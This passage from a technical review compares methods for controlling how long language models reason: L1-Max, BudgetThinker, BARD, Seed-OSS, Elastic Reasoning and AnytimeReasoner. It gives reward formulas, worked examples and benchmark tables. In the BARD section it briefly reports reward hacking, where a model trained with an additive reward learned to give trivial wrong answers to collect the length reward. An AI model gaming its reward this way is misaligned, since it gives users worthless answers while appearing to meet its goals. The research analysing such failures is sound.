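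A length term can impose a ceiling without this side effect. *LACONIC* penalizes a response by the number of tokens above its budget, divided by the budget, and responses within the budget get no penalty. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, rollouts of 400 and 900 tokens would both get a penalty of 0, and one of 1,500 would get 0.5. L1-Max's bonus suits a user who wants the answer in as few tokens as possible, while a penalty like *LACONIC*'s is better for one who sets a ceiling to control the worst case and is happy for the model to use every token below it.

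### Accuracy and token use

Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1-Max matched Agentica-4K, the control model trained with the same short context but no length requests, and that it often outperformed L1-Exact with as little as half the tokens. They attribute this to L1-Max using fewer tokens on easy problems, where L1-Exact has to reach its target length.

On AIME, L1-Max no longer matches Agentica-4K. It solved 27.3% of the 2024 problems and 21.5% of the 2025 problems, both 4 to 5 points below Agentica-4K. It scored 2.5 points higher than L1-Exact on the 2024 exam and 1 point lower on the 2025 exam, so neither L1 model is clearly better here. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested both L1 models and got nearly the same averages, with 27.7% and 21.0% for L1-Max. The reported spread on those figures is 4 to 5 points, which is larger than any gap between the two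 models.

Later tests give conflicting results on whether L1-Max or L1-Exact is better. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) reports that L1-Max scored 83.6% on MATH-500 with 1,796 tokens, while L1-Exact scored 79.9% with 1,959. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports the opposite order on the same problems, with 86.6% for L1-Exact and 84.7% for L1-Max. L1-Max's advantage is clearer when both models must be brief. In the original paper, it averaged 46.2% on the four mathematics sets with about 720 tokens, while L1-Exact averaged 41.2% with 758.

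Those averages don't show how reliably the model stays under a ceiling, and Aggarwal and Welleck don't report what share of L1-Max's responses did.

A user with a fixed number of tokens could also use them for several short attempts and take the most common answer. Aggarwal and Welleck found that one longer trace almost always did better with the same total number of tokens. Voting still raised L1-Max's accuracy considerably with a ceiling of 1,024 tokens, but it barely helped a Qwen mathematics model of the same size that wrote about as much. Short attempts can run in parallel, so voting may suit someone who cares more about waiting time than token use.

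### The comparison with GPT-4o

The claim that L1-Max beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rests on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Test | GPT-4o tokens | GPT-4o accuracy | L1-Max tokens | L1-Max accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 867 | 10.0% | 858 | 11.9% |
| MATH | 591 | 78.4% | 631 | 79.4% |
| AMC | 990 | 51.8% | 921 | 59.2% |
| Olympiad-Bench | 911 | 42.4% | 853 | 40.5% |
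| Average | 840 | 45.6% | 816 | 47.8% |

Most of L1-Max's 2-point lead over GPT-4o comes from AMC. Over the other three sets, L1-Max averages 43.9% and GPT-4o 43.6%. AMC scores are also noisy: *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports a 6-point spread in L1-Max's score on the 2023 AMC problems, not much less than its 7.4-point lead on AMC here. It is therefore safer to describe L1-Max as about as accurate as GPT-4o than as more accurate.

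Even a tie is notable for a model this small. At similar lengths, L1-Exact did no better than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a related model without reasoning training, while L1-Max scored about 5 points higher. So a model trained to reason at length could also write good short solutions, once its training rewarded short correct ones.

The comparison is weak evidence of the two models' general ability. L1-Max had gone through three rounds of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, counting the one that produced DeepScaleR, and all four tests consist of such problems. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024 without long reasoning, and several generations of models have since replaced it. L1-Max also uses far less compute per token, since it has only 1.5 billion parameters. Matching the lengths leaves out how much L1-Max improves with more tokens. Its AIME 2025 score nearly doubled,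 from 11.9% with a ceiling of 1,024 tokens to 21.5% with more.

### L1-Max as a baseline

Liu and colleagues compared the ceiling reward with their method, LASER. LASER gives a correct answer its full reward at any length and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer is within a target length set by the developer. An overlong correct answer therefore still scores well above a wrong one, unlike under L1-Max. A variant, LASER-D, adjusts the target during training and allows more tokens for harder problems.

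They applied the L1-Max reward to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the weaker model from which DeepScaleR was made, instead of using the released L1-Max model. The formula in their paper reverses the length difference, which would reward overruns, but this is probably a misprint because the resulting models wrote very short responses. The table averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

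| Training method | Length setting | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 10,177 | 56.9% |
| Hard limit | 2,048 | 943 | 45.5% |
| L1-Max reward | 1,024 | 959 | 47.5% |
| L1-Max reward | 4,096 | 1,245 | 51.4% |
| Hard limit | 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% |
| LASER-D | 1,024 | 2,862 | 57.5% |
| LASER-D | 4,096 | 3,520 | 60.3% |

L1-Max scored lower on average than LASER-D, but LASER-D used more than twice as many tokens in every run, so the averages don't compare the two at equal length. L1-Max scored 2 points higher than a hard limit in both comparisons, where the lengths were closer, and used about 400 fewer tokens in the second.

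Liu and colleagues also used budget forcing to stop each model's reasoning after 500 to 8,000 tokens. L1-Max did best at the tightest limits, then levelled off while LASER-D kept improving. This is probably partly because L1-Max used few of the extra tokens it was allowed. Moving from the 1,024 setting to the 4,096 setting added fewer than 300 tokens to its average response. The brevity bonus can't explain such short responses, because at an α of 0.01 the incentive to shorten them further ends 50 tokens below the ceiling. Training with many tight budgets, or with a short context, may have made the model brief in general.

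The method also became unstable when they enlarged the training context from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The reward fluctuated and stayed below that of other methods. They attribute this to the wider range of budgets, which leaves the model with few examples near any one length. Their choice of α may also have contributed, because it made the sloping part of the reward only 100 tokens wide. That is 2.4% of the smaller context and 0.6% of the larger one, so overlong responses would seldom have fallen within it.

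### Guessing a problem's difficulty

*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) tested the released L1-Max with ceilings of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and cut off any response that reached the ceiling. L1-Max was competitive with the paper's own method on OlympiadBench and AIME. That method penalizes each token more on problems that the model usually solves. The paper's main objection to L1-Max is that the user has to choose a ceiling before knowing how hard the problem is. *e1* raises the same objection to token budgets in general. Effort settings, which a later section covers, are meant to avoid this problem by letting the user ask for more or less reasoning relative to the difficulty.

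Aggarwal and Welleck reply that L1-Max can leave part of its budget unused. On this view, the user needs to know only the maximum number of tokens they will allow, and the model determines how many of those the problem needs.

Xiang and colleagues measured how much this happens by dividing the average number of tokens used on the hardest 30% of problems by the average on the easiest 30%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

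| Model | Hard-to-easy ratio |
|---|---|
| L1-Exact | 1.01 |
| L1-Max | 1.36 |
| DeepScaleR (original model) | 2.41 |
| Xiang and colleagues' method | 5.35 |

L1-Max adapts, but less than DeepScaleR, the model it came from, did before any length training. The true gap is probably wider, because the 4,096-token limit cut DeepScaleR off on many hard problems, which lowered its ratio. On some test sets, L1-Max used fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty. The gate may be partly responsible, because when every attempt at a problem fails, they all score 0 and training does not encourage longer attempts.

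The reply is therefore more convincing for easy problems than for hard ones. A generous ceiling does the user little harm when a problem needs only a few hundred tokens, but it doesn't ensure that the model will use the rest of the budget on a difficult one.

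## BudgetThinker: telling the model how much of its budget is left

L1-Exact and L1-Max get the requested length once, in the prompt, and must then track how much they have written. Language models are poor at this without special training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, collected 1,000 summaries of roughly 100 to 400 tokens from three small models, then gave each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. One model, a version of Llama, estimated word counts much better than token counts and also kept to word limits better than to token limits. *LIFEBench* (2025) found the same decline in accuracy with requests of up to 8,192 words.

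An external counter can help a model meet a requested length. Xiao and colleagues used software that paused the model after each sentence and inserted the number of tokens written so far. Without any training, this reduced Qwen3-8B's average error in summary length from 52 tokens to 23, but it did not reduce the average error of the smaller Qwen3-4B. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to follow length requests, the version with the counter needed at most a quarter as much training as the version without it to reach similar precision.

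However, counting is only part of the difficulty. L1-Exact learned to come within about 3% of the requested length on average without a counter. The untrained models that Verma tested drifted toward a length that depended on the problem, which looks more like ignoring the requested length than miscounting.

### Eight control tokens

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a counter with a length reward. The prompt includes the budget, as in "Please answer within 2000 tokens." As the model writes its reasoning trace, software inserts special control tokens, each of which stands for a fraction of the budget.

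BudgetThinker uses eight control tokens, spaced an eighth of the budget apart. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the software inserts one every 250 tokens, and with 8,000, one every 1,000. The paper's formula puts the first at the start of the trace. The other seven mark the points where 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8 of the budget remains.

Eight tokens take up only 0.4% of a 2,000-token budget. Because they mark fractions of the budget, the model has only eight new tokens to learn, whatever the budget's size. Marking every 50 tokens with a different token would require 200 new tokens for a budget of 10,000. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) instead prompts the model to write a numbered countdown marker before every word. This needs no training, but it would more than double the length of a reasoning trace.

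The practical drawback is that Wen and colleagues had to modify the serving software. Xiao and colleagues warn that interrupting a model to insert feedback can slow large deployments, because the software generates many responses together.

### Training in stages

Wen and colleagues started with two Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its R1 model. They first fine-tuned these on 41,000 worked solutions of varying length. They set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50, so a solution of 1,730 tokens got a budget of 1,750. They added the budget to the prompt and the control tokens to the solution.

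The rounding leaves a small gap between the solution's length and its budget, which is meant to teach the model to stop when the answer is complete instead of padding. But the gap is never more than 49 tokens, and the 1,730-token solution uses 99% of its budget. The model is never trained on a 500-token solution with a 4,000-token budget, where padding would be more likely.

Wen and colleagues then ran GRPO on 14,000 mathematics problems. Every prompt in the first stage had a budget of 6,000 tokens, and later stages lowered it to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. They reasoned that a complete short solution is harder to write than a long one, so the model should start with the easier task. In a final phase, each batch used one of the four budgets, picked at random, so that the model would not forget how to use the larger ones.

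The budget stays fixed within each stage, so the reward can't teach the model to respond differently to different budgets. The model has to learn this during fine-tuning and retain it until the mixed phase.

### A reward based on relative deviation

reward = 0.7 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.15 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) + 0.15 × length part

length part = max(1 − γ × ((budget − tokens used) ÷ budget)², 0)

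Dividing by the budget makes the deviation relative. Suppose γ (gamma) is 1 and the response misses the budget by 500 tokens. The length part is 0.75 with a budget of 1,000 and about 0.996 with a budget of 8,000. L1-Exact's reward depends on the absolute deviation, so it falls by 0.15 in both cases.

In training, γ is 1 for responses under the budget and 16 for responses over it, so the length part of the reward reaches zero once a response is 25% over.

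| Budget | Length part, 500 tokens under | Length part, 500 tokens over | L1-Exact's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

A relative measure makes sense for a user who expects a short request to produce a short answer, but less so for one who pays by the token, since 500 extra tokens cost the same on any budget.

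The prompt sets the budget as an upper limit, but the reward is highest when the response uses all of it. A correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens of a 4,000-token budget gets 0.44 for the length part of the reward and loses 0.08 of its total reward. This penalty is mild, but it still favours padding on easy problems.

The reward is also additive, so wrong answers earn the length part too. If the format is right, a wrong answer that exactly fills the budget earns 0.30 and a correct answer of any length earns at least 0.85, so correctness affects the reward more than length does whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers. The table shows the rewards for the four rollouts from the earlier sections with a budget of 1,000 tokens, assuming they all have the right format.

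| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Length part | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | correct | 0.64 | 0.95 | +0.61 |
| B | 900 | correct | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.77 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 0 | 0.85 | +0.33 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | 0 | 0.15 | −1.71 |

L1-Exact's reward gave C an advantage of −0.25, and L1-Max's reward gave it no higher a score than D. With BudgetThinker's reward, training still reinforces C, but less than the shorter correct answers. As with L1-Exact, though, when all the answers in a group are wrong, training reinforces those closest to the budget, however small the weight on length.

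### Accuracy and adherence

Wen and colleagues used budget forcing to enforce the token limit in their tests and allowed 50 more tokens for the final answer. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter BudgetThinker did about as well as the original model and the pruning method ThinkPrune, which a later section covers.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.8% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
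| ThinkPrune | 15.2% | 22.8% | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| BudgetThinker | 16.3% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 28.9% |

On AIME, BudgetThinker's largest gain over the original model is 1.5 points, which is less than half a problem out of thirty. Wen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems need long solutions, which training can't easily compress. On the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023 problems, BudgetThinker averaged 4.2 points more than the original model and 5.7 more than ThinkPrune.

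They also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 after each training stage. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy and then the share of responses that finished within the budget.

| Budgets trained so far | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 79.6% / 47.0% | 85.2% / 67.8% | 86.0% / 76.2% | 84.6% / 85.6% |
| + 4,000 | 80.0% / 62.8% | 86.0% / 78.6% | 84.6% / 85.8% | 86.4% / 93.8% |
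| + 3,000 | 80.0% / 66.4% | 84.2% / 84.6% | 85.0% / 89.8% | 87.2% / 95.4% |
| + 2,000 | 83.6% / 86.8% | 84.6% / 95.4% | 84.6% / 97.2% | 85.2% / 98.6% |
| + mixed phase | 81.6% / 79.8% | 84.8% / 95.4% | 85.8% / 95.0% | 87.4% / 97.2% |

The tighter stages made the model much better at finishing in time but improved accuracy surprisingly little. After the first stage, only 47.0% of responses finished within 2,000 tokens, yet 79.6% of the answers were correct. Forcing an answer at the limit therefore accounts for much of the accuracy on problems like these, since at least 32% of the problems were answered correctly from a trace that the software had cut off. By the end of the 2,000-token stage, the share finishing in time had risen by 40 points and accuracy by 4.

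Wen and colleagues report that the tighter stages at first reduced accuracy at large budgets and that the mixed phase restored it, but the evidence is thin. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, accuracy rose over the first three stages, fell by 2 points in the fourth and then recovered. They sampled only one answer for each of 500 problems, so chance alone could produce changes of that size. The mixed phase more clearly affected adherence at 2,000 tokens, reducing it by 7 points.

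Adherence at 10,000 tokens reached 98.6% after a training stage that used only 2,000-token budgets. The model may have learned to write less at every budget. However, Wen and colleagues found that BudgetThinker's responses used more of the available budget than those of the other two models. They count this as an advantage, but accuracy on MATH-500 rises by less than 6 points between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, so using the larger budget brings little benefit.

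### Separating the signal from the reward

To see what the control tokens contribute, Wen and colleagues trained a version without them, so that only the reward controlled length. This version performed worse on MATH-500, and during reinforcement learning the gap between its response length and the budget closed more slowly and less steadily.

BudgetThinker also tested inserting a token every 50 or every 250 tokens. Marking each eighth of the budget worked best, and inserting one every 250 tokens worked better than every 50. The paper concludes that fractions are easier for the model to use and that frequent signals are intrusive. Another possible reason is that the 50-token version had 200 new tokens to learn, and those near the end of the range would seldom have appeared in training.

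A model trained only with supervised fine-tuning did worse than the full BudgetThinker at every budget. But that model lacks both the correctness and length parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the length part contributes. Training with control tokens and a reward for correctness alone would have shown this.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents, which are models that complete a task over many turns, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. In their main test, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters wrote Python code to operate simulated apps. At every turn, the software gave the agent its total and remaining budget of tokens, tool calls or turns in plain text.

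The signal had little effect without a reward for following it. Before training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of the episodes. Training it with a reward for completing the task improved compliance somewhat, but compliance was still weak and the model's token use hardly changed with the stated budget.

Rewards that depended on the budget worked considerably better. Lamb and colleagues compared ten of them by how far each fell short of the best result at each budget, counting only tasks completed within budget. A simple one, which gives 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise, fell short by 3.3 points on average. The best, which penalizes both how often and how far the agent exceeds the budget, fell short by 2.9. Giving −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount generally produced the best compliance but fell short by 6.0 points, perhaps because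 it made the agent too hesitant near the limit.

A model may need to see its remaining budget only during training. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) shows a search agent its used and remaining budget in the first phase of training, but not in the second phase or at inference.

### BARD: learning from compressed traces

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *BARD*, gave their model no signal during generation and relied on better training examples instead. DeepSeek-R1 wrote full reasoning traces, and Qwen3-32B compressed each trace once for each of three random budgets below its length. They therefore trained the student model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the same solution at several lengths, each paired with its budget, whereas each solution in BudgetThinker's examples has just one budget.

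GRPO followed, with a gated reward:

reward = accuracy × clip(α × (budget − tokens used) + 1, 0, 1)

This is L1-Max's formula with 1 in place of 0.5. A correct answer within the budget earns the full reward regardless of its length. Beyond the budget, the reward falls by α per token, so the penalty depends on the number of excess tokens rather than their proportion of the budget. The paper doesn't give the value of α.

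Niu and colleagues also tried adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. The resulting model kept to its budget very well but became much less accurate, because it had learned to get the budget reward by giving trivial wrong answers. They call this the "Additive Reward Trap".

BudgetThinker's reward is also additive, but it gives the model little incentive to take this shortcut. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a 50-token wrong answer would get the full budget reward in the additive version of BARD, as much as a correct answer gets for accuracy. In BudgetThinker, it would get less than 0.01 for its length. The penalty for unused budget encourages padding on easy problems, but it also stops the model from giving up early on hard ones.

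Niu and colleagues report that BARD was more accurate than budget forcing at small budgets and, with a large enough budget, beat a version trained without budgets. To test whether the compressed traces were necessary, they ran the reinforcement learning on a model that had seen only full-length traces. That model did not respond to the budget at all. The scores in the table weight accuracy and the share of responses within budget equally, and are averaged over GPQA-Diamond and two years of AIME.

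| Model | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length traces only | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| BARD | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

This score favors models that write very little. A model that wrote no reasoning and got every answer wrong would score 0.50, only slightly less than BARD at 3,000 tokens. The scores also cast some doubt on the claim of precise control. On AIME 2024 with 3,000 tokens, BARD scored 0.444, so its accuracy and adherence add up to 0.888. This means at least 11% of its responses exceeded the budget, and the higher its accuracy was, the larger that share must have been.

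Niu and colleagues call the compressed traces indispensable, but L1-Exact learned to follow budgets through reinforcement learning alone. The reward may explain the difference. When every rollout is far over the budget, BARD's reward gives them all zero and the model learns nothing, while L1-Exact's reward still gives shorter ones a higher score. L1-Max, whose reward has the same weakness as BARD's, started from a model that could already follow a budget.

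### Seed-OSS: a model that keeps its own count

Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance released in August 2025, writes reports of its token use into its reasoning. The model card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), gives an example with a budget of 512 tokens. The first report reads "I have used 129 tokens, and there are 383 tokens remaining for use." Two more follow, at 258 and 393 tokens. A final report states that the budget is exhausted, and the model begins its answer.

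The prompt template in ByteDance Seed's *Update readme, chat_template (#4)* sets how often the model reports on its budget: every 128 tokens for a budget of 512, every 256 for 1,024, every 512 for 2,048 and 4,096, and every 1,024 for anything larger. Each report takes roughly 20 tokens, so four reports use about 15% of a 512-token budget, ten times as much as BudgetThinker's eight control tokens would.

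ByteDance describes the figures as the model's estimates. The model therefore still has to count, but only from one report to the next, and Xiao and colleagues found that models judge the length of short texts fairly well. But an error in one report can carry over to all the later ones, as seems to have happened in an example in vLLM's *Seed-OSS-36B Usage Guide*. In the first report, the model puts its usage at 138 tokens after only 38 words, which would normally be about 50 tokens. It adds plausible amounts to that figure in the later reports, so it probably declared its budget exhausted while it still had some left.

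ByteDance recommends budgets in multiples of 512, because it trained the model extensively on those, and advises setting any budget below 512 to zero, which skips the reasoning. It reports that scores on AIME and on programming problems rise with the budget, while scores on a simple instruction-following test fluctuate. The model card doesn't include the reward or how often the model stays within its budget, so it is hard to judge how well self-reporting works compared with a counter in the software.

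## Elastic Reasoning: training a model to answer from an unfinished chain of thought

A token limit usually covers a model's whole response. Because the reasoning comes first, a long trace can use up the limit before the model starts its answer. When Zavidnyi and colleagues limited Qwen3.5-4B to 4,000 tokens, the model ran out of tokens on 96% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, even though it could often have given the right answer by then.

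In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce set separate budgets for the reasoning and the answer, and train the model to answer well from reasoning that the software has cut short. Unlike in L1 or BudgetThinker, the model is not given the budget and its reward has no length term, so the cut is the only pressure on length.

### Separate budgets

The user's total budget is the sum of a thinking budget and a solution budget. If the model finishes reasoning within the thinking budget, it goes on to write its solution. If it runs out first, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, as in s1's budget forcing, and the model writes its solution from the unfinished reasoning. The solution budget is reserved in both cases, and was 1,000 tokens in most of the tests.

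Reserving tokens for the answer can help even when the total is large. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) compares a total limit of 16,384 tokens to the same limit with reasoning capped at about 13,000. The cap raised accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 80.3% to 82.8%. The developers suspect that the cap ended traces stuck in repetitive loops.

Xu and colleagues found that separate budgets worked better than plain truncation or s1's method, but a model not trained for them still did badly when the budgets were small. DeepScaleR, the model L1 was made from, solved only 4.8% of AIME 2024 problems with 1,000 tokens for each part.

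### One training rollout

The team trained DeepScaleR with GRPO for 200 steps, with a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for the solution.

1. The model receives a mathematics problem, with no mention of length, and starts reasoning.
2. If it is still reasoning after 1,000 tokens, the software inserts the closing marker.
3. The model writes a solution of at most 1,000 tokens.
4. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
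5. GRPO compares this reward with those of the other rollouts for the problem.

Suppose all four rollouts in a group reach the thinking limit and one still produces the right answer. Its advantage is +1.73, and the other three get −0.58. Under an ordinary 1,000-token cap, all four would have scored 0, so the model would have learned nothing. Here, training reinforces both the first 1,000 tokens of reasoning and the solution that used them.

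To see which part had improved, Xu and colleagues had one model write the reasoning and another write the solution. The trained model is called E1-Math-1.5B and is unrelated to the effort-setting study *e1*. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, always with 1,000 tokens for the solution.

| Reasoning by | Solution by | 500 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | 2.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
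| E1-Math | DeepScaleR | 3.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | E1-Math | 10.8% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| E1-Math | E1-Math | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

With 500 thinking tokens, most of the gain comes from better solutions. But 1,000 tokens is a lot for a solution that follows 500 tokens of reasoning, and E1-Math may have learned to continue its reasoning in the solution. Its solutions on AIME got slightly longer as the thinking budget shrank.

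Extra reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because an unfinished trace can contain more useful information than the model that wrote it uses in its answer. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave unfinished traces to Jev, a separate model that picks among multiple-choice options without writing out reasoning. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, Jev was 8.6 points more accurate than the original models were when forced to answer, measured on the questions where their reasoning was cut off.

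### Accuracy at trained and untrained budgets

E1-Math was trained with a single pair of budgets, but its accuracy rises steadily from 500 to 3,000 thinking tokens. The model never sees the budget, so it only has to answer from whatever reasoning is there. Training with thinking budgets of 500, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens worked no better than training with 1,000. A second round of training at 3,000 lowered accuracy at that budget from 27.9% to 26.7%, though a change this small on thirty problems may be noise.

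In the paper's headline comparison with L1, on AIME 2024, L1-Max scored 27.1%, L1-Exact 24.2% and E1-Math 35.0%, but E1-Math had no budget and a 24,000-token context. With 3,000 thinking tokens and 1,000 for the solution, E1-Math scored 27.9%, about level with L1-Max. The two also tie on MATH-500, where E1-Math used about 10% fewer tokens. E1-Math's clearer advantage is that it took less compute to train, since L1-Max needed 820 steps with responses of up to 4,000 tokens.

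E1-Math also kept more of the original model's ability to benefit from long reasoning. Without a token limit, it scored 6 points below DeepScaleR's 41.0% on AIME 2024 and used 32% fewer tokens. A likely reason is that a rollout still unfinished at 1,000 tokens could earn the full reward, so training did not discourage long reasoning. In an experiment covered in a later section, Zavidnyi and colleagues also found that forcing answers during training preserved accuracy at large budgets, but did not improve it at small ones.

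For programming, Xu and colleagues trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview for just 30 steps with the same two budgets. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces contain competition problems, and HumanEval+ contains short, easier tasks.

| Model | Thinking + solution tokens | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1-Code | 1,000 + 1,000 | 37.3% | 1457 | 88.3% | 17.9% |
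| E1-Code | 2,000 + 1,000 | 41.6% | 1604 | 89.6% | 28.5% |
| E1-Code | 4,000 + 1,000 | 47.0% | 1771 | 92.0% | 41.9% |
| E1-Code | No limit | 58.4% | 1987 | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| DeepCoder | No limit | 58.1% | 1945 | 90.8% | 71.7% |

Before this training, DeepCoder scored below 10% on LiveCodeBench whenever its budget was under 4,000 tokens, even with separate tokens reserved for the solution. Thirty training steps are unlikely to have taught it much new programming. It seems more plausible that DeepCoder could already solve many of these problems but didn't write a usable program when its reasoning was cut off. Without a limit, E1-Code matched DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench with an average response of 11,145 tokens, compared with DeepCoder's 17,815.

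### Scoring one trace at several cut points

Elastic Reasoning cuts each training rollout at most once, so the reward measures only whether the model could answer at that point. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, cut the same trace at several points and score an answer at each. They call their method AnytimeReasoner, after anytime algorithms, which can give their best answer so far whenever they are interrupted.

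The method treats the budget as a random draw from a fixed list of cut points, b₁ to bₘ, with probabilities P₁ to Pₘ. The training objective is the expected score, averaged over problems and traces:

expected score = P₁ × r(first b₁ tokens) + P₂ × r(first b₂ tokens) + … + Pₘ × r(first bₘ tokens)

Here r is the model's chance of answering correctly from that much of the trace. If the trace ends before a cut point, the model answers from the whole trace.

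Suppose there are three equally likely cut points, at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and a trace reaches the right answer after 3,000. Its scores are 0, 1 and 1, so its expected score is (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. A trace that reaches the answer after 5,000 tokens gets 0.33. An ordinary correctness reward would give both traces 1.

Qi and colleagues also tested probabilities proportional to the budget, which in this example are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The two traces then get 0.83 and 0.50, so finding the answer late lowers the reward less.

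The main experiment used eight traces for each problem, each cut at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model wrote four answers at each cut, and the fraction that were correct was the estimate of r. That makes 128 answers per problem, but each has at most 128 tokens and reuses the computation already done for the trace. Training took less than 10% longer than with GRPO. The token limit on answers also leaves the model little room to continue reasoning in them, which it could do in Elastic Reasoning.

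### Assigning credit within a trace

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. With several cut points, training can be more selective, because a token can only affect answers given after it. Budget Relative Policy Optimization therefore credits each token with the part of the expected score that comes from later cuts. It then subtracts a baseline, which for the kth of m segments is:

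baseline = (k − 1)/m × V₁ + (m − k + 1)/m × V₂

V₁ is what the remaining cuts would contribute if the trace kept scoring as it has so far, with recent cuts weighted most. V₂ is the average contribution of those cuts across the group. The first segment has no earlier scores, so its baseline is the group average alone. Baselines for later segments depend more on the trace's own earlier scores.

The table shows this calculation for four traces with the three equally likely cut points, where the weight of earlier scores halves with each step back. The last column shows the advantage from the final answer alone. It omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Qi and colleagues did in their baseline.

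| Right answer from | Expected score | Advantage, tokens 1–2,000 | 2,001–4,000 | 4,001–6,000 | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.17 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| Second cut | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.39 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Third cut | 0.33 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Never | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.08 | −0.75 |

Each successful trace gets its largest advantage in the segment where it reaches the answer. If the first trace continues to 6,000 tokens, its last 2,000 tokens get almost no credit, whereas a reward for the final answer alone would reinforce all the tokens equally. Without using a length penalty, the method thus removes most of the reinforcement for text after the answer. It can also discourage a slow but successful start (−0.17 in the third row).

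Qi and colleagues prove that the expected score can't exceed accuracy on complete traces, and argue that raising the score should therefore raise that accuracy. The proof assumes that the model always extracts the best answer so far, so extra reasoning never makes its answer worse. Even under that assumption, the expected score could rise from 0.4 to 0.5 while accuracy on complete traces stayed at 0.6, so evidence that the accuracy improves has to come from experiments.

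### Results against GRPO

In the Elastic Reasoning experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested on five benchmarks. The first column of results shows accuracy averaged over 32 evenly spaced budgets up to 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Average over budgets | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning scored at the last cut only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
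| AnytimeReasoner, larger budgets more likely | 45.6% | 52.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal probabilities | 46.0% | 52.5% |

AnytimeReasoner beat GRPO by up to 3 points on average over the budgets and by about 2 points at the full 8,000. The version in the third row achieved nearly two-thirds of the larger gain without rewarding the model for reaching an answer early. It was still trained to write answers at all four cuts, and it used the new baseline. So learning to answer from unfinished reasoning, together with less noisy training, seems to matter more than the early rewards.

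For comparison, Qi and colleagues added a length penalty to GRPO, which reduced the reward for a correct answer by up to 0.2 as the trace approached 8,000 tokens. The penalty also shortened the reasoning, but it lowered accuracy and made training unstable. During training with a 7-billion-parameter model, AnytimeReasoner led GRPO by up to about 5 points in average accuracy across budgets, but its lead at the full budget was less consistent.

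### Forced stops after ordinary reinforcement learning

A model may cope better with forced stops even if its training never included them. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 525 of s1's long reasoning traces. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems with this reward:

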